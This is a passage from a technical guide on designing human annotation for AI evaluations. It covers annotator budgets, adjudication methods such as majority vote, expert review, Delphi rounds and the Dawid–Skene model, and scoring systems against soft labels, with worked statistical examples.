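Three of the datasets concern safety or offence. DICES has the 350 chatbot conversations described earlier. Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 annotators, with about five ratings per comment. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 texts for offensiveness, though each person saw only some of them.

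The table compares two ways of scoring the models. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the annotators'. Total variation measures how far the distribution of a model's answers is from that of the annotators' answers. For each, the table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was significant and the number of annotators per item that produced the lowest p-value at that budget.

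| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: annotators per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When models were compared on accuracy, having more items worked better than having more ratings per item. In the simulation, the models also gave *K* answers per item, which were combined by majority vote. As *K* rose, the weaker model's occasional wrong answers were less likely to change its most common answer, so its accuracy moved closer to the better model's. In an example based on Toxicity with 2,500 ratings, the better model had higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but in only 56% with 25 ratings on each of 100 items.

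Total variation needs more annotators because one person's answer can't show how opinion is divided. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for Google, that the usual one to five annotators are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team allocates them well.

The advice on accuracy holds mainly when there are few possible answers. In simulations where one answer was more common than the rest, the best number of annotators for accuracy was 1 with two possible answers, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With twelve possible answers, a single person's answer is a poor guide to the most common answer.

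The very high numbers for total variation need more caution. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 per item covers only six conversations. Six may be enough to distinguish two simulated models that differ by a general distortion, but they could easily miss that a real chatbot handles insults well but gives dangerous medical advice. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other patterns of error or check their results on newly collected data. The best number of annotators also depends on the statistical criterion. On the same three datasets, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with five to seven annotators per item, not 80 to 140.

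A budget of 1,000 ratings is also too small for many comparisons. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations for numerical ratings and found that a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 ratings, to distinguish two models by their average error. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the annotators' average, adding items helped more than adding annotators. If the two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, a small change in either usually doesn't affect which model is closer, so measuring each error precisely helps less.

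### Following annotators from item to item

*Forest vs Tree* treats the ratings as if a different group of people rated each item. In practice, one annotator usually rates many items and is about equally strict on all of them. If 40 people each rate the same 125 conversations, the 5,000 ratings reflect only 40 people's standards. Having the same people rate more conversations won't average out their quirks.

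Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings from DICES, which suits this because every annotator rated every conversation. In one version of the simulation, they drew ratings separately for each conversation, regardless of who gave them. In the other, they drew annotators and kept each person's ratings together. They changed 30% of the weaker model's answers at random.

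Ignoring which annotator gave each rating made the results look more certain than they were. With 5,000 ratings and 40 annotators per conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when annotators' identities were ignored and 0.045 when they were tracked. When 20% of the weaker model's answers were changed, the difference in accuracy became significant at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking it was not significant at any number of ratings up to 50,000.

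In the Toxicity dataset, by contrast, the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A team that divides its items into batches should therefore resample whole batches and annotators when it calculates confidence intervals.

The follow-up also weakens the simple rule that more items are better for accuracy. At the smallest sufficient budget, even without tracking, the best number of annotators for accuracy was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, and it was still one only on Toxicity. The results may have changed because the follow-up resampled real answers instead of drawing them from fitted distributions, and because it distorted the weaker model differently.

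One annotator may have looked best for Toxicity because the dataset has so few ratings per comment. Drawing 100 ratings from five people repeats their answers and can't show how a sixth person would rate the comment. Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five annotators and found that its p-values began to behave like those for Toxicity. They suggest the small number of annotators may be the reason.

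### Why one rating was enough for translations

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a fixed scheme converted the errors into scores. Because every translation had three ratings, they could simulate smaller studies by sampling from the ratings.

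They measured how often a repeated study would rank the translation systems the same way. To count as a match, the second study had to put every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order. In both languages, rating *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

Most of the conflict with the Google simulations comes from a difference in goals. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, for which the variance formula favours one rating per item, whereas the strongest case for many annotators in *Forest vs Tree* comes from total variation, which compares ranges of opinion. The translators were also trained professionals applying a detailed error scheme, so new documents probably added more information than second opinions would have. Riley and colleagues tested only one and two ratings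 per item, so their results cannot show what happens with ten or more.

Their conclusion may not apply to other annotators. They had only seven translators for German and six for Chinese, and they warn that it may be less applicable to people without expertise. They also cite a 2015 study of crowdworkers, in which Graham and colleagues found that a translation needed at least 15 ratings before its average correlated well with the reference scores. Graham and colleagues needed a reliable score for each translation, however, which isn't necessary to rank systems.

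How a team assigns items to annotators can matter as much as how many ratings it collects. For German, a stable ranking of systems was roughly twice as likely when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the assignment was random.

### Whom to ask

These calculations can't show whether a team has asked the right people. If the rubric depends on specialist knowledge, adding laypeople can make the labels less accurate. Suppose each layperson has a 40% chance of correctly judging whether a dose is safe. A majority of three would be right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, even though the larger group's labels would be more reliable.

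*KαLOS finds Consensus* cites a study in which non-pathologists labelled medical images. Their combined labels stopped improving after about six people per image. Such a plateau shows that adding more people of the same kind won't help much, but the combined labels may still be worse than a pathologist's.

Experts are the wrong annotators for measuring what users will accept. A team that relied on the stricter trust-and-safety experts in DICES would underestimate how many ordinary people found the replies safe. A larger crowd would only have made the estimate of the crowd's view more precise, not resolved its disagreement with the experts.

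A team using a descriptive rubric must also decide which users count. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotations vary with the text and the annotator, notes that representing a whole population takes many annotators per item, which small research groups may not be able to afford. If a group makes up 10% of the population, five randomly chosen annotators will include nobody from it 59% of the time. A team would need 29 annotators for a 95% chance of including at least one.

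One person can't represent a group, either. Even if ten people from the group rate a reply and five call it unsafe, the true share in the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Recruiting equal numbers from each group gives better estimates for the small groups, but the team then has to weight the results to describe the whole population. For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and 70% of its members consider a reply unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. The figure for the whole population is 25%, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers from both would give 45%. The population's majority label is "safe" no matter how many people the team asks, so readers will see the group's objection only if the team reports its answers separately.

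A uniform pool of annotators can look better than a mixed one because people with similar backgrounds may agree more. If a team had asked only college graduates about the chatbot that suggested tea for a cough, their labels would not have shown that people with less education mostly disagreed with the graduates. Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. Homan and colleagues point out that significance tests estimate the error from random sampling and don't detect an unrepresentative sample.

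PainterBench's pool was balanced by gender, but everyone in it was a crowdworker with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% acceptance rate. Their ratings show what experienced crowdworkers find creative, and art teachers might rank the drawings differently. Having a second group rate some of the same drawings would test this. It takes much less work than repeating the whole study, but the shared drawings have to include some on which the two groups could reasonably differ.

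## Settling disagreements into a gold label

A team that needs one gold label per item has to settle the items on which annotators disagree. It can count votes, ask another person to decide, have the annotators discuss the item, or estimate whose labels deserve more weight. The finished dataset doesn't show which method the team used, but the choice can change enough labels to affect a system's score.

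### Majority vote

A majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its annotators chose. If three annotators are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.8, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the majority vote of three annotators who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, as for the laypeople judging doses earlier, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

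One dataset can contain both kinds of item. Suppose each annotator is right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, which involve drug interactions that few of the annotators know about. The majority is then right on 88% of all items, but more than half of the wrong gold labels are in the difficult tenth.

Shared errors also weaken the vote. Suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but half of everyone's mistakes come from a rubric clause that they all misread in the same way. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%. Eleven annotators would reach 98.8% if all their mistakes were independent, while three would be no better than one if all their mistakes were shared.

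A team also needs a rule for items without a majority, such as a 2–2 split or three annotators who each choose a different label. In a safety test, counting ties as "unsafe" sets a stricter standard than counting them as "safe", so the team should choose the rule before it sees how any system scores.

### Calling in a third person

Two annotators can label every item, with a third labelling only those on which they disagree. When there are two possible labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change an item on which the first two agree. The team also pays for fewer labels. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of items, so each item needs an average of 2.32 labels instead of 3.

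The drawback is that nobody checks the items on which the first two annotators agreed. The table shows how much this matters even if the third person never makes a mistake.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three | Two annotators, with a perfect expert settling disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 96% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 84% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 64% |

On the hardest items in the table, the first two annotators are both wrong 36% of the time, and the expert never sees those items because the annotators agree on them. A team can estimate how common such errors are by adding an unmarked random sample of agreed items to the disputed ones the adjudicator reviews.

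Zhao's (2026) Brandeis University lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* describes the usual procedure for expert adjudication. The team finds the items annotators disagreed on, an expert reviews each one and decides the final label, and the team may revise the guidelines if the disagreements follow a pattern. Zhao recommends expert adjudication for high-stakes tasks, evaluation benchmarks and work that requires specialist knowledge, and notes that it is slower and more expensive than voting.

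Expert adjudication assumes that the expert is more accurate than the annotators on the disputed items, which are usually harder than average. Someone who is right about 95% of all items may do much worse on these. Seniority is a poor predictor of who will do best. A senior doctor probably knows more than a junior one about treating a cough, but not about whether users will find a reply condescending. The best adjudicator for a rubric that applies a company's policy may be the person who knows that policy best.

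Medicine has some of the most careful expert adjudication, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the breast-biopsy study described earlier, the three experts who set the reference diagnoses had to settle a quarter of the slides by discussion. Three other experts might have settled some of those slides differently, so a pathologist who disagreed with the reference was not necessarily wrong.

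A single adjudicator would make this problem worse. Pathologists often contradict their own earlier diagnoses of atypia, so a senior pathologist who settled such cases alone might reverse many of the decisions a few months later, and the dataset would not show it. The team could estimate how often this happens by having the adjudicator decide some cases twice without recognising them.

### What the adjudicator sees

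An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels may start from them instead of from the item. Two "unsafe" labels from respected colleagues make a third more likely, even if the adjudicator would have chosen "safe" without seeing them. But if the annotators' labels and reasons are all hidden, the adjudicator may miss a detail that one of the annotators noticed. A reasonable compromise is for the adjudicator to decide without seeing any of these, record the decision, then read the annotators' reasons (without their names or job titles) and decide again. The team can then count how often the reasons changed the decision.

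Showing the adjudicator the output of the system under test is more harmful, because it biases the standard towards that system. If an automated judge and an adjudicator are each right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of items. If the adjudicator sees the judge's verdicts and adopts them on half of the items where the two would have differed, agreement rises to 91%, although the judge has not improved.

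Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) call this the rubber-stamp effect. In *TenetBench*, they prevented it by never showing annotators the verdict of the language model used as a judge. The benchmark tests whether AI models help professionals such as notaries and nurses break their codes of ethics. The judge decides whether each answer conflicts with a particular clause of the code, and specialists judged 1,860 of the same answers to check its verdicts.

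However, the specialists and the judge shared another cue, a pair of notes describing the ethical tension in the scenario and how the request might lead to a breach. Anichkov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement between people and judge could come from these notes. Removing the notes overturned 13% of the judge's verdicts in a set of 300 answers that it had previously judged to be violations. The specialists never judged the answers without the notes, so the effect on the human labels is unknown.

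Some teams now use a language model as the tie-breaker. In a workflow that Zhao describes, the model gives its reasoning on every disputed item. If it agrees with one of the annotators, the team accepts that label and flags it. Otherwise, the team sends the item to an expert. Zhao says this cuts the expert's work by 40–60%, but warns against making a language model the sole adjudicator of evaluation data, since the data may later be used to test models from the same family. With yes/no labels, however, this workflow does make the model the sole adjudicator, because two annotators who disagree have already given both possible answers. The model must agree with one of them, so no item reaches the expert.

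### Discussion and Delphi rounds

In a structured discussion, annotators first label the item alone and write down their reasons. The team can compute agreement from these independent labels. The annotators then read or hear each other's arguments, and each label the item again. The method assumes that an argument can resolve the disagreement, for example by pointing out a sentence that one annotator overlooked.

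In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested when deliberation resolves disagreements by having crowdworkers discuss disputed cases in two text-classification tasks, one objective and one subjective. Whether the workers could resolve a case depended on how much and why they initially disagreed, and on how much and how well they deliberated. The researchers concluded that deliberation can make answers more accurate and that verbal discussion is important to the process.

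The finding about accuracy matters most for tasks where some answers are plainly wrong. If one annotator misread a chatbot's recommendation of 50 mg as 500 mg and another points this out, the discussion has corrected an error. If they disagree about whether a joke about religion is acceptable, a unanimous second round shows that somebody gave way but doesn't establish that the group's answer is right. The rules should therefore let annotators record an item as unresolved instead of requiring them to agree on a label.

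A Delphi process is meant to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. The experts never meet. Each one answers alone and explains the answer, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and explanations. They then answer again, for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because nobody knows who gave which explanation, the experts have less reason to defer to senior colleagues.

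Anonymous raters can still be swayed by the group's answer, though. Suppose five clinicians rate how urgently a chatbot should respond to a teenager's message, and give 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The coordinator reports a median of 3, and the clinician who answered 5 moves down to 3. If that clinician was the only one to notice a passing mention of saved-up pills, the second round has more agreement but is less accurate. The coordinator can make this less likely by asking the clinicians furthest from the median to explain their ratings and sending the explanations to everyone.

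Dropouts can also create a false consensus. If the clinician who answered 5 had stopped replying, the spread of ratings would have narrowed even though nobody changed their mind. The team should report how many experts finished each round, and decide in advance how many rounds to run and how much agreement counts as consensus. Because every round takes time, Delphi is more practical for a few dozen important items, or for the anchor examples in a rubric, than for thousands of chatbot replies.

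### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote counts a careless newcomer and a careful expert equally. The team could give the expert more weight if it knew how accurate each person was, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels that the team is trying to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate accuracy without those labels. They were interested in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is unknown.

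Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often he or she gives each label to items of each true kind. One annotator might mark 95% of harmful replies as harmful but also 30% of safe ones. The estimation procedure alternates between the labels and the matrices:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
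2. Treat those guesses as correct, and use them to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, then step 3, and continue until the probabilities barely change.

To find a label's probability, step 3 multiplies how common the label is by each annotator's probability of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. It then divides by the total for all labels so that the probabilities add up to 1.

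From the second pass on, step 2 counts fractions of items. In one of Zhao's examples, an expert called three of five sentences positive. Those three currently have probabilities of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.90 of being positive, and the other two have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. The five sentences therefore count as 2.78 positive ones, of which the expert recognised 2.63, so the expert's estimated accuracy on positive sentences is 2.63/2.78, or 0.95.

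This alternation is called expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", though the result can depend on the initial guesses. Zhao says it typically takes 5 to 20 passes.

Step 3 is short enough to do by hand for a single item. Suppose three annotators judge a chatbot's reply. Two, each with an accuracy of 0.6, label it "harmful", and the third, with an accuracy of 0.95, labels it "safe". Assume also that harmful and safe replies are equally common and that each annotator is equally accurate on both.

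| | If the reply is harmful | If the reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such replies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First annotator says "harmful" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second annotator says "harmful" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third annotator says "safe" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Product** | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| **Probability** | 10.6% | 89.4% |

The majority label is "harmful", but under the model the probability that the reply is harmful is only about 11%. The third annotator's answer of "safe" is 19 times as likely for a safe reply as for a harmful one (0.95/0.05), whereas each answer of "harmful" is only 1.5 times as likely for a harmful reply as for a safe one. At these accuracies, eight of the weaker annotators would have to agree to outweigh the stronger one.

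Zhao compared the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting in a simulation with 80 items, three possible labels and three annotators per item. The annotators came from a pool of four: an expert, a fairly good annotator, one who overused the "negative" label, and one who answered at random. Majority vote was right on 71.2% of the items and Dawid–Skene on 78.8%. When a fairly reliable annotator replaced the random one, Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 1.2 points. The exact figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. A lead of 7.6 points is six items, but Zhao also reports that the methods differed on 12 items, with Dawid–Skene right on eight and majority vote on four, which would make the lead four items.

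### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on easy and difficult items of the same kind. In the worked example, the third annotator's accuracy of 0.95 might come mostly from obvious cases. If that annotator's accuracy is only 0.6 on borderline replies like this one, the probability of "harmful" rises from 11% to 60%. The model also assumes that accuracy stays constant over time, which is false if people tire or learn.

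It also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose two of three annotators copy each other. They always form the majority, so the first pass rates them as perfect and marks the third wrong wherever they disagree. Later passes reinforce these estimates, even if only the third annotator is reading the items.

Differences of opinion can have the same effect. Suppose five annotators judge 100 replies. All five call 40 harmful and another 40 safe. The remaining 20 offer mild medical advice, such as suggesting tea for a cough, and the same three annotators call all of these safe while the other two call them all harmful. The first guess, by majority vote, is that all 20 are safe. The three therefore appear to make no errors, while the other two appear to call a third of all safe replies harmful.

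On the next pass, the model treats the 3–2 split on medical advice as near-certain evidence that the replies are safe, because the three annotators who called them safe now appear perfect. It has also rated the other two as unreliable, so their warnings will count for less on every other kind of reply. If the team had happened to recruit three people who objected to medical advice and two who didn't, the same procedure would have rated the objectors as perfect and the others as too lenient.

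The model gives annotators who hold a minority view a low accuracy estimate because it treats every label that differs from the estimated truth as an annotator error. Zhao warns that the model may not help with subjective tasks, where a true label may not exist. A team can check for this problem by seeing whether the annotators with low estimated accuracy agree with one another. People who click at random rarely reject the same replies, but the two annotators in the example reject the same 20. Their disagreement with the majority calls for a decision about the rubric, or a scoring method that keeps the whole distribution of answers, rather than a lower weight for their labels.

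### Does a better model give better rankings?

A team may care less about individual labels than about which AI system ranks first. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the ranking changes when some annotators are left out. It compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene, and its own variant, which uses the Dawid–Skene model's probabilities as partial credit. In the worked example, if a safe reply earns 1 point, the system would get 0 under majority vote, 1 under Dawid–Skene and 0.89 under the variant.

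The choice between majority vote, Dawid–Skene and partial credit mattered most when annotators disagreed often. On MT-Bench, where 65 people compared responses from six models and were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, partial credit gave the most stable rankings and majority vote the least stable. On ConvAbuse, a set of abusive conversations with chatbots where annotators were unanimous 78.4% of the time, all three methods gave the same, perfectly stable ranking of the two systems. On a small set of medical summaries, majority vote and Dawid–Skene were slightly more stable than partial credit. In simulations where up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, every method ranked the systems with over 98.8% accuracy.

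These results make a weaker case against majority vote than the paper's theory does. Bonagiri and colleagues claim that if even one item is decided by a single vote, leaving out annotators must make the expected ranking less than perfectly stable. But one changed label can't reverse a ranking unless two systems are nearly tied. Their proof mentions this condition, but the formal claim omits it. Majority vote was also perfectly stable on ConvAbuse, although annotators disagreed about more than a fifth of the responses.

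A ranking can also be stable without being accurate, as an alphabetical ranking of the systems would be. If the model has rated a minority of annotators as unreliable, its rankings may be steadier partly because those annotators' labels now have little effect. Bonagiri and colleagues themselves warn that such models can obscure genuine minority perspectives. A sensible precaution is to compute the scores with both majority vote and the model, and to examine the items responsible for any difference.

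### The same answers, settled differently

TenetBench shows how much the method of settling disagreements can affect a result. In its human check, three specialists judged each answer, and an adjudicator decided the cases where they disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on whether an answer broke the code 75% of the time, so one person decided about a quarter of these labels.

Of the 1,860 answers, 660 were responses to legitimate requests. Anichkov and colleagues calculated the share that people had judged to break the code in three ways:

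| How the labels were settled | Share judged to break the code |
|---|---|
| The adjudicator's label wherever there was one | 13.6% |
| Majority of the three specialists, with the adjudicator only breaking ties | 18.9% |
| Every specialist's label counted separately | 21.3% |

The first two figures correspond to 90 and 125 answers, so the adjudicator must have cleared at least 35 answers that most of the specialists had marked as violations. The automated judge found violations in 12.3%, or 81 answers. That is 10% fewer than in the adjudicated labels, a difference too small to be statistically significant, but 35% fewer than in the majority labels. The judge therefore appears about as strict as people when compared with the adjudicated labels, but too lenient when compared with the majority labels.

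Neither comparison is obviously right, because the adjudicator may have corrected a mistake that the specialists shared or may have been more lenient than they were. Anichkov and colleagues write that an adjudicated label is by construction less noisy than a single annotator's, but one person decided the labels for the disputed quarter of the answers. They do report all three figures, so readers can see how much depends on that person.

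Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, give an even clearer example, because they settled the same labels several times and published each result. They studied tests in which an AI model is supposed to use a tool, such as a program that runs its code. If the software between the model and the tool doesn't recognise the request's format, the test records that the model never tried to use the tool. To count these lost requests, Wang and Sang wrote a classifier that searched the model's raw output for them. People then checked 98 outputs, including 40 in which the classifier had found a request. The classifier's precision is the share of those 40 that people confirmed.

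| How the labels were settled | Confirmed, out of 40 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator alone | 28 | 0.700 |
| First annotator, after rechecking disagreements with the classifier | 38 | 0.950 |
| Second annotator alone | 39 | 0.975 |
| Third person settles every item without unanimous agreement | 36 | 0.900 |

The first annotator disagreed with the classifier on 13 of the 98 outputs. Wang and Sang showed these 13 again with only the passage the classifier had matched, and 10 labels changed, all to match the classifier. Many of the changes were probably justified. In 11 cases the annotator had seen a block of code, taken it for the model's answer and stopped reading before the request, and in another the annotation sheet had cut off the relevant passage. But nobody rechecked the outputs on which the annotator and the classifier agreed, so the procedure could only raise agreement,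 even if both had made some of the same mistakes.

Wang and Sang noticed this and started again. A second annotator labelled all 98 outputs without seeing the earlier labels or the classifier's labels. Wang and Sang also set a new rule in advance: a third person, equally blind, would settle every output on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. The third person settled 15 outputs and disagreed with the classifier on six of them.

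All four figures describe the same 40 outputs, so the differences between them can't come from which outputs were sampled. These differences also affect the paper's main estimate. The classifier found lost requests in 80 of 100 outputs from the largest model. If its precision is the same for that model as in the sample, about 72 of the 80 are genuine at a precision of 0.900, 78 at 0.975 and 56 at 0.700.

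The last method is the most trustworthy because the rule was set in advance and the adjudicator was blind, not because the figure is lower. It still misses items on which both annotators and the classifier made the same mistake, because those items counted as unanimous and nobody reviewed them. For example, Wang and Sang had stored only the first 4,000 characters of each output, so neither the annotators nor the classifier would have seen a request that came later.

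### Records to keep

Wang and Sang could find the fault in their first adjudication because they had recorded which 13 outputs they rechecked and how each label changed. If they had overwritten the old labels, only the 0.950 figure would have remained. Zhao likewise advises teams to keep the original annotations and to document the method, decision and reason for every adjudicated item.

For one disputed reply, a sufficient record might look like this:

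| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Original labels, with anonymous annotator codes | A14 unsafe, A22 safe, A31 unsafe |
| Version of the rubric | 2.1 |
| Why the item went to adjudication | Annotators disagreed |
| Who adjudicated | Pharmacist, code P03 |
| What the adjudicator saw at first | Conversation and rubric, but no labels or system verdicts |
| First decision | Safe |
| Decision after reading the annotators' reasons | Unsafe |
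| Reason | The reply gives a dose without asking the user's age |
| Did anyone still object? | Yes, A22 |

The team should also keep the adjudicator's decisions on any items that the annotators agreed on but that were included as a check, and the date it fixed its rule for choosing which items to adjudicate. If it used a statistical model, it should save the starting guesses, settings and final probabilities as well as the labels. With these records and the original labels, someone who distrusts the adjudicator can recompute every system's score by majority vote, or without the disputed items, and see whether the conclusion changes.

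## Scoring systems against the spread of human answers

Voting and adjudication reduce several answers to one label. A team can instead keep the distribution of annotators' answers for each item, called a soft label, and score a system by how closely its predictions match that distribution. This makes sense only if the minority's answers are worth predicting, and researchers disagree about when they are.

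### One right answer or several

In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised the idea that every item has a single true label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) summarises their view as being that a single label discards essential information in subjective tasks such as recognising emotions. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for disagreement that can be well founded. Basile and colleagues call the assumption of a single truth a "gross oversimplification". They point out that researchers who evaluate machine translation have long accepted several correct translations of a sentence, and argue that the same problem arises when a system interprets text.

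Other researchers would rather remove the disagreement. Basile and colleagues describe a 2009 proposal by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman to test systems only on easy items, those on which annotators mostly agree. Basile and colleagues object that this loses information and may raise scores while hiding what the task is really like. But they also list slips of attention among the causes of disagreement, and systems don't need to predict those.

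A single label is most justified when a fact or a written rule settles the question. Suppose a reply recommends twice the maximum dose of a painkiller and three of ten annotators miss the error. A system that gives a 30% probability that the dose is safe has predicted the annotators' mistake. Rules also have to apply equally to everyone. If a company's policy forbids dosage advice, the ruling on a reply shouldn't depend on which annotator read it.

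Soft labels are most useful with a descriptive rubric, such as one for recording whether users find a joke offensive, because the minority's answers are then part of the result.

A yes-or-no decision can depend on how many people chose each label, so the common argument for single labels, that decisions need one answer, is weaker than it looks. A platform has to either hide a joke or leave it up, but it could decide to hide anything that at least 30% of users find harmful. To apply that rule, it needs an estimate of the share, because a joke that 35% find harmful would be labeled "safe" by majority vote.

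### Two predictions for one split item

Suppose six of ten annotators call a reply harmful. One system gives a probability of 0.6 that the reply is harmful, and another gives 0.99. Both systems' most likely answer is "harmful", so they score the same against the majority label. They would also score the same against one annotator drawn at random, since each would be right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy against the soft label separates them:

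cross-entropy = −(sum over labels of the annotators' share × ln of the system's probability)

The first system's cross-entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67, and the second's is −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) = 1.85. Lower is better, and nearly all of the second system's penalty comes from the four annotators who gave the answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.01. If the team had computed cross-entropy against the majority label instead, the scores would have been 0.51 and 0.01, and the overconfident second system would have scored better.

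Even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this item, because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the annotators' answers, which measures how evenly those answers are divided. The minimum is 0 on a unanimous item, so average cross-entropies from two datasets are hard to compare unless the team subtracts the minimum. Subtracting it on this item leaves scores of 0 and 1.18.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem. It averages the annotators' distribution *P* and the system's distribution *Q* to get a midpoint *M*, then measures how far each is from it:

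JSD = ½ × (sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) + sum of *Q* × log₂(*Q*/*M*))

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, and Jensen–Shannon distance is its square root. Manhattan distance is simpler. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes soft accuracy, which sums the smaller of the two distributions' shares for each label.

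| Measure | System that predicts 0.6 | System that predicts 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 | 0.45 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.78 |
| Soft accuracy | 100% | 61% |

Soft accuracy, the share of the annotators' answers that the system predicted correctly, is the easiest measure to explain to an outsider. Kurniawan and colleagues found that their soft measure matched people's preferences better than the alternatives did, though the correlation was modest.

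### Choosing a measure

Cross-entropy penalizes extreme confidence much more than the other measures do. If the second system raised its prediction from 0.99 to 0.9999, its cross-entropy would double to 3.68, while its Manhattan distance would only rise from 0.78 to 0.80. The harsher penalty is useful if users will act on the system's confidence, but a few extreme predictions can dominate the average.

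*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for yes/no labels in its competition, citing evidence that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan distance suits these labels better. But Manhattan distance can favor a wrong prediction over the correct one when there are few annotators. Suppose 10% of users would call a reply harmful, and the team asks five people. There is a 59% chance that none of the five calls it harmful. A system that predicts 0% gets an average Manhattan distance of 0.20, while one that predicts the true 10% gets a worse 0.24.

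Cross-entropy doesn't have this fault because it is based on a strictly proper scoring rule. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) defines this as a rule whose expected score is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution. The soft Brier score, which adds up squared differences instead of absolute ones, also has this property and penalizes extreme predictions less. With only a few annotators per item, a team should report either cross-entropy or the soft Brier score alongside any Manhattan distance.

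Rating scales need a measure that accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps predicted ratings must move to match the real ones. In one of the competition's examples, four people rated how close in meaning a question about seeing an alien was to one about seeing an alien craft. On a scale from −5 to 5, their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system that predicts 1 for everyone is close to the average rating, but its distance is 3.25. One that predicts −2 for half of the people and 4 for the other half has a distance of 0.75, because its predictions reflect the split between low and high ratings.

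### Errors in the soft label

A soft label is an estimate of how a larger group would answer. If 60% of users would call a reply harmful, three annotators will all give the same answer 28% of the time, and the label will show no disagreement. Inoshita notes that small panels make opinion look less divided than it is, and that emotion datasets typically have only about three annotators per item. Sampling error also limits how well systems can score. Even a system that predicted the true figure of 60% would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the soft label with five annotators, and 0.24 with ten.

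More annotators reduce this sampling error, but they don't remove the effect of carelessness. If one person in five clicks at random, about 10% of the answers for a harmless reply will be "harmful". Because these careless clicks look like a minority opinion, a system that predicts 10% scores better against the answers (a cross-entropy of 0.33) than one that predicts a more sensible 1% (0.47).

Inoshita tries to separate careless answers from real ambiguity by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives an answer unrelated to the item, and estimating how often from the person's answers across the dataset. Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, Inoshita's model doesn't give each annotator a full table of error rates, because real ambiguity could then be counted as annotator error. It still depends on an assumption about what careless answers look like. Attention checks and repeated items are better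 evidence of carelessness, but the team has to include them while collecting the labels.

### Scores for each group

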